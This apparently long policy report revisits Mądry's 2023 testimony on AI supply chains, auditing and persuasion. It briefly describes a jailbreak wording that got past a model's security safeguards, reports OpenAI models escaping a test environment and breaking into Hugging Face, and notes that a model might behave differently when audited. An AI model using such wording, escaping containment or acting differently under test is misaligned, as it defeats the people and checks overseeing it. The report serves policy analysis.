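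Newcomers often get their money from companies that also sell to them. Nvidia invested in xAI, whose main data centre opened with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Cen and colleagues also found longer loops:

1. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi.
2. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX.
3. MGX invested in OpenAI.
4. OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft.

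Mądry described problems spreading from suppliers to the companies that depend on them. Financial ties can also spread problems in the other direction, from customers to suppliers. If OpenAI could not pay Microsoft for the computing it has ordered, Microsoft would lose a major customer just as its investment in OpenAI was losing value.

### Do open-weight models reduce the dependence?

Mądry's argument about power is weakest for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Once a company has a copy, the developer can't withdraw it, raise its price or change it without warning. The company can also move it from one cloud provider to another.

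The 2026 map shows some evidence of this. Together AI, which runs open models for customers who don't want to run them themselves, ranks furthest upstream of all model suppliers. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, is among the fifteen best-connected suppliers of products and services.

The map probably understates how much companies rely on open models, because the researchers searched for deals. A company that rents a model from OpenAI may announce a partnership, but one that downloads a free model has no deal to announce.

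Open weights, however, solve only part of the problem. The best open models come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones, so a company that needs the most capable model still has few suppliers to choose from. Large models also need expensive chips, so the company still depends on Nvidia and the big cloud providers. And a thousand hiring products built on one open model would share its flaws, just as they would if they were built on a closed one.

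Many companies download their models from Hugging Face. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Companies that already had copies of their models could keep using them, but an attacker who altered the models on such a site could affect everyone who downloaded them afterwards.

### What happened when models went offline

Mądry asked the House what would happen downstream if a base model suddenly went offline. The clearest test came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The company received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

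Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak.

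Forrester's *Total Recall* reports security researcher Katie Moussouris's description of the method. Asking Fable to review code for security problems triggered its safeguards, but asking it to "fix this code" did not, although the whole process took several steps and some manual work. If Anthropic understood the order correctly, this case combines two of Mądry's subjects, because someone found wording that made the model misbehave and every customer lost access to the model as a result.

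Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. Customers were to start regaining access on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026).

The damage to other businesses was probably small, because few could have rebuilt a product around Fable in three days and all of Anthropic's other models remained available. The same order would do far more harm if it covered a model that companies had relied on for a year. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to find out how deeply they have built AI models into their work and to plan for losing them. It also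 suggests they may need to know their AI users' nationalities.

In another withdrawal, in June 2025, Anthropic used its own power as a supplier to cut off most of Windsurf's paid direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf made a popular programming tool, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had less than five days' notice. It bought some access through other companies and offered its users a discount on Google's model. The newsletter had warned in June 2023 that a base-model company could favour some customers over others in this way.

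Ordinary breakdowns have been more common but much shorter. In December 2024, a new monitoring system overloaded OpenAI's servers, and ChatGPT and the company's developer service were down or unreliable for about four hours. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users at the same time.

So far, none of these failures has done damage on the scale of the worst failures of ordinary software. To show how a small upstream change can have enormous effects, Hopkins and colleagues cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which stranded millions of air travellers in July 2024.

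### Who has to answer for a biased hiring tool?

Mądry's main example was a hiring product that turns out to discriminate. A lawsuit alleging such discrimination was already under way when he testified. Derek Mobley had sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, in February 2023. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

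Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to go ahead. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed over part of their decision to its software. That would be the case if the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, as Mobley alleged, but not if it simply carried out the employers' instructions.

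In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. She did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

The ruling partly answers the question Mądry left open, since the seller of a hiring product may be liable for it alongside the employer. The reasoning doesn't easily extend to a company that makes a general-purpose base model. Such a company hasn't agreed to choose anyone's staff, so it would be hard to call it the employer's agent. In Mądry's example, a federal agency found the discrimination. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which has made private lawsuits like Mobley's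 more important.

The European Union has divided the work in advance. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, gives each layer of the hiring example its own duties:

- The developer of the base model must document it and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks and reduce them.
- The seller of the hiring product must manage its risks, check its data for bias and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use.
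- The employer must follow the seller's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system.

An employer that substantially changes the product, or sells it under its own name, takes on the seller's duties. This is close to what Mądry had in mind when he asked whether each company should have to tell the others how it designed its part.

Only the first set of duties is in force, and it has applied to new models since August 2025. The other two were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring. For now, the EU regulates the top of this chain more heavily than the rest, while the American case is about the middle and bottom.

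The Act also doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to compensation. Separate EU rules on defective products, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, come closer to solving Mądry's puzzle about harm that is nobody's fault. They make the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, and can make the maker of a faulty component liable too. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job.

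### Who can get a mistake put right?

A right to sue is not much use to someone who can't find out what went wrong. Hopkins and colleagues considered this problem in a 2025 paper on redress with Kevin Klyman of Stanford and the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey. They distinguish four responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening again. Each response must be possible, and the companies involved must either agree to it or be forced to accept it.

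Their example is a hospital that uses one company's AI to turn doctors' speech into notes and another's to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both connect to a third company's patient records system. The speech company releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The notes become less accurate, so the sepsis model misjudges some patients' risk. Several hospitals stop using the sepsis model, although its maker has changed nothing.

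What the hospital can do depends on who owns the different parts:

- If one company supplies everything, it can trace the fault most easily, because it sees the whole system. But it can also blame the way the hospital uses the product, and the hospital may have to replace the whole package to get rid of one bad part.
- If one company makes all the models but another runs the records system, the records company may notice that something changed after the update. The hospital may still have to give up both models to be rid of one.
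- If every part comes from a different small company, the hospital can easily change to another sepsis model. The new one may read the same faulty notes, however, and the companies may not know of each other's existence.

More competition would therefore not automatically help the people who are harmed, because it gives customers more bargaining power but makes the cause of a problem harder to find. Patients are in the worst position in all three cases, since they didn't choose any of the suppliers and may never learn that AI was involved. Mobley, by contrast, knew whose software was on the employers' websites.

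Hopkins and colleagues argue from a hypothetical case. They did not interview hospitals or count how often anyone obtained redress, so their conclusions about which arrangement is better for whom are still untested.

### A verdict on each prediction

- Few companies upstream and many downstream. Mądry was right about the shape of the industry and about the cost of entry. "Very few" was too strong, because several newcomers found the money and open-weight models gave customers another option. The tightest squeeze is in chips, which he left out.
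- One flaw in many products. This remains likely but unproven outside experiments. Mobley's complaint fits the pattern, with one supplier's software allegedly rejecting the same man again and again, but no court has established that it did so unlawfully, and the case isn't about a base model.
- A base model suddenly going offline. It has happened, and with less warning than most customers would have planned for. The consequences have been mild because the interruptions were short or another model was available.
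- Confusion about responsibility. He was right, and the law is slowly catching up. The biggest gap in the US is the liability of the base-model developer, the company whose mistake could affect the most people.
- Power for the companies at the top. The Windsurf case bears him out. What he didn't foresee is that a government could exercise the same power over everyone downstream by giving an order to a single company.

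## What did he ask Congress to do, and what followed?

Mądry asked Congress to question AI companies first and regulate them afterwards. He also wanted the government to learn about AI by using it, instead of leaving the technology to large companies. The newsletter later described what such questions might cover and how an outsider could check the answers. Federal and state governments have since demanded a lot of information from AI companies, but mostly about the most powerful models. The main federal reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

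### Questions before rules

Mądry gave most of this advice at the hearing in response to Gerald Connolly. He had just told Nancy Mace that he worried less about a Terminator-style catastrophe than about companies building generative AI only to maximise profit and adoption, as he thought they had done with social media. He wanted the government to "step up". Connolly replied that Congress had been very reluctant to regulate technology and entrepreneurs had gained "awesome power" as a result. He asked why anyone should expect AI to be different.

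According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Mądry answered that regulation was "a very important tool" for keeping technology in line with the interests of society. But rushed rules might be premature, and even then too slow for such a fast-moving target. He thought the government should start by asking companies:

- what they are doing, and why
- what the objectives of their algorithms are
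- how anyone would know whether the algorithms were meeting those objectives
- how the government could have a say in choosing them.

Connolly still "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal regulation. Mądry said this was exactly his worry and added, "let's have conversations we can have now."

This makes sense as a reply to Connolly, because a committee can question a company next month but may need years to pass a law. But a company can refuse to answer, or answer vaguely, unless someone has the power to compel it. Congress can issue subpoenas and some agencies can demand documents, but Mądry didn't say who should ask the questions or what should happen to a company that gives bad answers.

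His question about objectives also works better for some kinds of AI than for others. A social media company can state the objective of its feed, such as keeping people on the site longer, and a regulator can object to it. For ChatGPT, the literal answer is that OpenAI trained it to predict the next word and then to produce answers that people rate highly. A regulator would learn almost nothing from this about how a hiring product built on the same model treats applicants. Developers have since come closer to answering the question by publishing documents about how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec in 2024.

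Mądry twice used the word "abdicate", which MIT News put at the top of its account of the hearing. He told Connolly that the government could not abdicate AI to big technology companies, "as capable as they are", because they have different priorities. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, later asked how the region was doing. Mądry said it would do a great job but that the country should not leave such an important technology to Silicon Valley alone. Eric Schmidt interjected, "Speaking as a professor at MIT." Mądry agreed and said that he liked Silicon Valley, where he was working three months later.

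When Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts asked how to train enough technical staff, Mądry said that people learn AI best by applying it to real problems, and that the government has plenty of those. He said specialists could join for three to five years and then take their experience back to the civilian economy. He thought the Defense Department's research agency had done its part, but that "silly" organisational problems had left the department "completely crippled" when it tried to adopt AI.

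The transcript does not include his replies to the written questions from Mace and Connolly. In May 2023 he published *Aleksander's Congressional Q&A* in the newsletter, under his name alone. It is a lightly edited selection of answers he gave after his testimony.

### What the other witnesses wanted

Schmidt put competition with China first. He asked for public funding of basic research, more skilled immigrants and a civilian academy that would train people in technology in return for government service. He said companies and scientists would invent the future, and Congress could then "work on the edges where you have misuse". He expected Europe's lead in regulation to keep it from leading in anything else.

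Schmidt proposed more definite rules than Mądry did. He said online platforms should know where their content comes from and who their users are. He also said they should have to publish how their algorithms work and be held to what they publish. That last rule would legally require platforms to answer some of Mądry's questions.

Merve Hickok wanted legislation immediately. Without it, she said, Americans, their companies and their allies were "lost" about what US policy was trying to achieve. When Jimmy Gomez of California asked whether it was too late for guardrails, she said it was not. She also asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, to issue its long-delayed rules for their use of AI. It did so in March 2024, after a presidential order set a deadline, and the Trump administration replaced the rules a year later.

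Scott Crowder focused on what companies could do internally, recommending that each appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board. His employer, IBM, already had both, so it would not have had to change anything to follow his advice. An ethics board can stop a bad product before anyone outside the company hears of it, but its members work for the people who want to sell the product.

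Mądry's position was between Schmidt's and Hickok's. Hickok's approach risked fixing rules around the technology of early 2023, and OpenAI released a much better model, GPT-4, six days after the hearing. Mądry's approach risked putting off the rules indefinitely, which was Connolly's point about social media.

Winter and Bullock (2026) have since defended a similar middle course in *Radical Optionality*. They recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to act, and they reject the idea that making AI safer necessarily slows it down. They also make explicit a condition that was only implicit in Mądry's testimony, which is that asking questions is useful only if somebody in government can understand the answers and act on them.

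Daniel Ho and colleagues at Stanford were also wary of a rush to regulate, but in *AI Regulation* they applied the same caution to disclosure and auditing as to stronger measures such as licensing. They warned that computer scientists may propose infeasible or illegal solutions, while lawyers may propose technically impossible rules. Even a duty to answer questions therefore needs careful design, and the newsletter was most useful on that point.

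### What does a 20% risk score mean?

The newsletter, Thoughts on AI Policy, made the advice more concrete, though not always under Mądry's name. In June 2023, Cen and colleagues told regulators to watch the prices and technical updates of companies that sell base models, and to watch whether these companies push liability onto customers or favour some customers over others. They also wanted competition authorities to be sceptical when such companies buy businesses further down the supply chain. In August, the newsletter published *Three proposals for regulating AI*, by Cen, Hopkins, Struckman and Videgaray. Mądry was not an author of either post, so neither is good evidence of what he wanted.

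He helped write two posts that September with Cen, James Siderius, Cosimo Fabrizio and Martha Minow. The posts closely match two of the questions he had given Congress, about what an algorithm is for and how anyone would know whether it works.

*Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, starts with a weather app that forecasts a 20% chance of rain in Boston. This could mean that it will rain for a fifth of the day, or that it would rain on 20 out of 100 days with the same conditions. It could also mean that two out of ten forecasters expect rain, that rain is certain but only over a fifth of the city, or that rain is certain but light. Someone dressed for a wedding might take an umbrella in some of these cases but not others.

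Suppose a hiring product gives an applicant a 20% chance of succeeding in a job. The low score might reflect the applicant's abilities, or it might mean only that the applicant studied chemistry and the company's one previous chemist did badly. An employer can't tell which from the number, and the product's designers may not know either. Developers often call a model's output a probability simply because it falls between 0 and 1.

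One technical solution is to adjust the score to the person who will read it. Cen and colleagues give the example of a patient who can have surgery or follow a strict regime of diet and exercise. The patient's condition has a 70% chance of getting worse without surgery. The AI has learned that this doctor tends to avoid surgery and that most patients give up on the regime, so it reports 90%. This may lead to a better decision on average, but the patient then thinks diet and exercise are almost hopeless, when they could work well for someone who persists.

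The adjustment can also go out of date. If the doctor reads a new study and becomes more willing to operate, the AI will keep correcting for a bias the doctor no longer has. And a doctor who finds out about the adjustment may stop trusting the scores altogether.

The group preferred to require a "specification", a short description of the product, like the instructions and warnings that come with an electrical appliance. The designer would have to state:

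- what information goes into the system, what comes out, and what each item means
- where the training data came from and when it was collected
- what the main parts of the system do
- how the system produces its output, including the goal that its designers trained it to pursue
- when anyone updates it.

They thought a specification might have helped in a case that Ziad Obermeyer and others had studied. US hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it predicted how much each patient would cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. If the specification had plainly described the score as a forecast of spending, a hospital might have spotted the problem early.

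A duty to announce updates would also address one of the supply-chain problems, since the maker of a hiring product could retest the product whenever the base model changed. But the maker can't include anything in its specification that its suppliers haven't disclosed. The group admitted that many users might lack the background to understand a specification. The specification is also meant for the person using the product, so a rejected applicant might never see it.

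### How much must an auditor see?

A company's description of its own product is only as good as the company's honesty, so somebody has to check it. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare four things that an auditor might ask to see:

| Access to | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the company collected its data carefully and covered different groups | The same data can produce a fair model or a discriminatory one |
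| Training procedure | What the developer told the model to optimise and what checks it ran | It gives away the most trade secrets, and similar procedures can produce very different models |
| Untrained model | What goes in, what comes out and how the parts fit together | How the model behaves depends on its training |
| Trained model | How the model responds to any input the auditor chooses | It may not show which of the developer's choices led to a decision |

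Twitter had released something close to an untrained model earlier in 2023, when it published the code of its recommendation algorithm. Readers learned that half the posts in a user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow, but they could not tell from the code alone which posts the trained system would promote.

Cen and colleagues concluded that access to the trained model was the most useful, and that "black-box" access was often enough. With black-box access, an auditor can submit any input and see the output but can't look inside the model. They compared this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Auditors could then ask for limited access to the other three where they needed it. The group also suggested capping the number of inputs, because unlimited inputs could in principle let someone copy the model.

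In the post, the group preferred questions to rules, as Mądry did in his testimony. The group did not want auditors to give developers a list of permitted objectives, because there is no "right" set and developers might comply by making their systems less accurate for a small but important group. But a duty to disclose and justify an objective remains useful when people change their minds about what is acceptable.

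Black-box access has more serious limits than the post suggests, even for a hiring product. The group wanted auditors to test calibration, among other properties. A hiring product is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% chance of success would succeed. To test this, an auditor needs the applicants' outcomes as well as their scores, but the employer knows the outcomes only for the people it hired. If the product wrongly gives good applicants low scores, they don't get the job, and nobody collects the evidence that would expose the mistake.

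Volkswagen's diesel cars are a less comforting comparison than the crash test. The company programmed them to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Inspectors who measured only the exhaust missed this for years. An AI auditor with black-box access likewise has to trust that the model being tested is the one customers get, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

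*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, took the opposite view, arguing that auditors can attack and understand a model better if they can examine its internal workings. Mądry's best-known research supports this argument. The defence he and his co-authors proposed in 2017 relies on finding the most damaging small change to a picture, which they do using calculations from inside the model. Someone who sees only the outputs can still search for such changes, but the search takes longer and may miss the worst ones.

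The disagreement is partly about what the audit is for. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, ties the amount of access to the question an audit is meant to answer. Inputs and outputs may be enough to show whether a product discriminates unlawfully, but commenters told the agency that auditors would need much more to assess the damage malicious users could do with an advanced language model. Mądry's group took its examples mainly from hiring, medicine and social media, so its conclusion fits ordinary products better than the severe dangers that governments have since focused on.

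### Did the government ask?

The US government did start asking AI companies questions, but there is no evidence that it did so because of Mądry's testimony. Lawfare connects the flurry of policy proposals in Washington to the release of ChatGPT, which had alarmed policymakers. The subcommittee seems to have focused on other parts of the hearing. The House Oversight Committee's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Poses Great Risks but Safe Integration Will Yield Positive Results*, highlighted Schmidt's warning about China and Mace's concern that red tape might hold back progress.

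Mace held the series of hearings she had promised. The next ones dealt largely with the government's conduct. The House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) records the subcommittee questioning officials that September, including the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security. The topic was at least close to Mądry's advice that the government should learn by using AI. The December hearing covered White House policy on AI, and the March 2024 hearing was titled "White House Overreach on AI".

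The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, came closest to what Mądry had described. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a long demand for records, including records of how the company dealt with false statements about people that its models generated. In January 2024 it used its legal power to compel answers from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments in and partnerships with one another.

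President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created a more regular reporting duty. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. No released model was known to have reached that level. The order addressed part of Mądry's first question, about what companies were doing, but it did not require them to justify their objectives. It also did not cover the hiring tools and other everyday products mentioned in his testimony.

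The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden could therefore impose the reporting requirement without Congress, and his successor could remove it the same way. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

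States had already begun to act. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024 (Foundation for American Innovation, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, 2024). A year later he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

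These were two among many. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, urged Congress to adopt a single set of national rules, Scientific American reported. Almost three years after the hearing, Connolly seemed right not to count on rapid federal regulation.

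The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these reporting laws. OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office that its models had escaped from a test environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. Under California's law, for example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if somebody is killed or injured, although a model that deceives its developer can count in some circumstances. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US law and policy, said after a series of such failures that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory reports and a power to investigate serious incidents.

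That April, members of Congress were still early in their discussions of AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a subcommittee roundtable where each member aired worries about the technology. William Timmons, who also attended the 2023 hearing, asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to make pornography with someone's likeness. James Walkinshaw, who won Connolly's seat after his death in 2025, was alarmed that federal employees might be putting sensitive government data into chatbots. By then the government was learning about AI by using it, as Mądry had recommended, but with little assurance that it was doing so safely.

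## What did he tell the Senate three months later?

On 13 June 2023, Mądry told a Senate subcommittee that AI would make it cheap to deceive and persuade enormous numbers of people individually. Experiments have since shown that AI is very persuasive when people agree to discuss politics with it, but the covert persuasion he described had little effect in the closest test so far. There is now enough AI fraud for the FBI to count it, and AI-made political advertising has grown quickly. Companies and governments have adopted many of his remedies in part. His most ambitious idea was that AI companies should check their customers as banks do, and only fragments of it have been put into practice.

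### A new employer and a new subject

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the hearing on AI and human rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), lists Mądry only as an MIT professor. He disclosed in a footnote to his written statement that he had recently gone on leave from MIT to work at OpenAI, and that he was testifying "solely in my personal capacity and as an MIT faculty".

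The footnote matters because his proposals would have placed new duties on OpenAI. They don't obviously favour the company, since most would have cost it money. But a large company can afford identity checks and monitoring more easily than a small rival can, and he didn't mention that cost. He thanked Cen, Ilyas and Videgaray for their help, as he had in his House statement, and the newsletter of Hopkins and colleagues republished the text the next day under all four names. The text is therefore better evidence of his MIT group's views than of OpenAI's.

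He discussed how people get information and decide whether to trust it. He left out supply chains, and he mentioned discrimination, inequality and existential risk at the start only to say that he would not go over them again.

### One sender, a million conversations

Mądry argued that three things were changing at once. AI could make realistic text and pictures, and would soon make realistic video. Its language was persuasive, partly because people instinctively assume that only a human can talk that way. AI was also cheap enough for anyone to use, even without technical skill.

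None of these was new by itself. A skilled con artist can win a victim's trust but has to spend hours on each one, while a spammer can reach a million people but only by sending them all the same clumsy email. With AI, one person can hold a different conversation with each of a million people.

He described several kinds of harm:

- Fraud. AI could write a message tailored to its victim and then carry on the whole exchange. Bots that pass as human would also defeat the tests that websites use to keep bots out.
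- Blackmail. A program could take people's photos from social media, edit them into compromising scenes and demand money not to publish the results.
- Covert persuasion. A Facebook "friend" who chats about sports, films and food might really be an AI agent that occasionally slips in some politics or a product. One person could also run what looks like a mass campaign, with bots in place of supporters.
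- Addictive companions. Lonely people might find an attentive AI friend hard to give up, which would give great power to whoever controlled it. Mądry hoped that such companions would do good too.
- Loss of trust in records. Courts and businesses rely on contracts, recorded testimony and video, and soon anyone might plausibly say that a record was fake.

Another witness, Jennifer DeStefano, had experienced the first of these. She described how a scammer imitated her daughter's voice, pretended to have kidnapped her and demanded a ransom, according to *US Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

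Mądry said that, as far as he knew, the persuasion campaigns would all be legal, which was not quite right. Since 2019, California has banned passing bots off as human to sell people something or influence their vote.

### How persuasive is AI?

The largest experiment on this question supports Mądry's emphasis on conversation but not on personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models, most of which tried to change their minds about a political issue. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations with two OpenAI models shifted these ratings 41% and 52% more than short messages written by the same models. A month later, more than a third of the effect of one model's conversations remained.

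Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it could also make their claims less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

AI can also sway voters. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that chatbots supporting Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment doesn't show what a disguised AI could do.

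Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

The AI's advantage came from sending nearly 300 words in under a second. An AI posing as a human friend would have to give up that advantage, because a friend who wrote that fast would not pass as human for long. It would still be as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, for a tiny fraction of the £140 an hour that the canvassers earned.

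AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A campaign that wanted lasting results would have to keep talking to people or reach them shortly before they voted.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 14,779 people could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A campaign might gain more by using bots to mobilise its existing supporters than by having them stand in for supporters, which is the use Mądry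 imagined.

### A test of the friendly persuader

All of these experiments paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Mądry's "friend" has to wait for a suitable moment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this. They built a chatbot like ChatGPT, recruited US voters and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

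1. One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
2. For the second group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.
3. The third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views vary, while the single open argument moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a ballot proposal, the covert method would have produced a shift of about 1 percentage point and the open one about 21.

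The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When the chatbot did raise the subject, its passing remarks persuaded few people. Users whose habits created more openings saw more of its arguments but did not change their minds any more than the others. People in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

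This is the best evidence against Mądry's forecast, but a fake friend differs from a chatbot in ways that might matter. A friend can start conversations and choose the subject, and people may care what a friend thinks of them. The participants also knew they were in a study. But a campaign would first have to persuade many strangers to befriend its bots, while the researchers could pay people to take part.

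### Fraud, advertising and companions

The 2025 edition of the FBI's annual internet crime report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts all reported losses from internet crime at about $21 billion, so AI's known share was about 4%.

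The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average, possibly because investment scams are expensive with or without AI. The true total is probably higher, as the FBI acknowledged, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. Since this was the first separate count, it doesn't show how fast AI fraud is growing. Total reported losses rose 26% in a year, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, but the FBI's figures don't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

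Mądry expected AI-made political advertisements to spread sooner than they did. He cited an advertisement from that month in which Ron DeSantis's campaign used fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, and said there would be "much, much more very soon". There were hardly any AI-made advertisements in the 2024 elections. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on them, and PolitiFact concluded that AI had not played an outsized role in spreading misinformation.

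Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the advertisements. In one, the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. Other campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

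These figures confirm that campaigns would use AI to make realistic content. They provide little evidence about personalised persuasion, because a television advertisement still shows every viewer the same thing.

The evidence on companions is harder to interpret. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab reported on 981 people who had used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not control how much time each person spent with the chatbot, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

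### Can tools show what is real?

Mądry proposed four kinds of tool and warned that none would be foolproof. He thought they could still add "friction" that would make abuse harder, and give lawmakers something to build on.

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company puts in its model's output. Mądry cited a text watermark by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which a secret rule favours certain words each time the model chooses one. Anyone who has the rule can check a passage by counting the favoured words. If the rule favours half the vocabulary, an ordinary 200-word passage will contain about 100 favoured words, and a passage with 140 almost certainly came from the model.

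Rewording the passage with another model can remove the watermark, and a company has to choose to add one. Mądry doubted that the market would give companies enough reason to do so. OpenAI's conduct later supported his doubt. In August 2024, it confirmed that it had developed a watermark for text but was still considering whether to use it. One of its concerns was that people could get around the watermark by translating or rewording the text.

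Watermarks have worked better for pictures. Google adds one to images from its models. PolitiFact reported that when Texas governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what looked like a female version of Talarico, Google's Gemini identified it as made mostly or entirely with Google's AI. But this check can't rule out that a picture is AI-generated, because someone may have made it with another company's model.

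Detection tools look for signs of AI without the developer's help. Mądry expected this approach to be harder, and it has proved especially difficult for text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, a month after the hearing, because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it had identified only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

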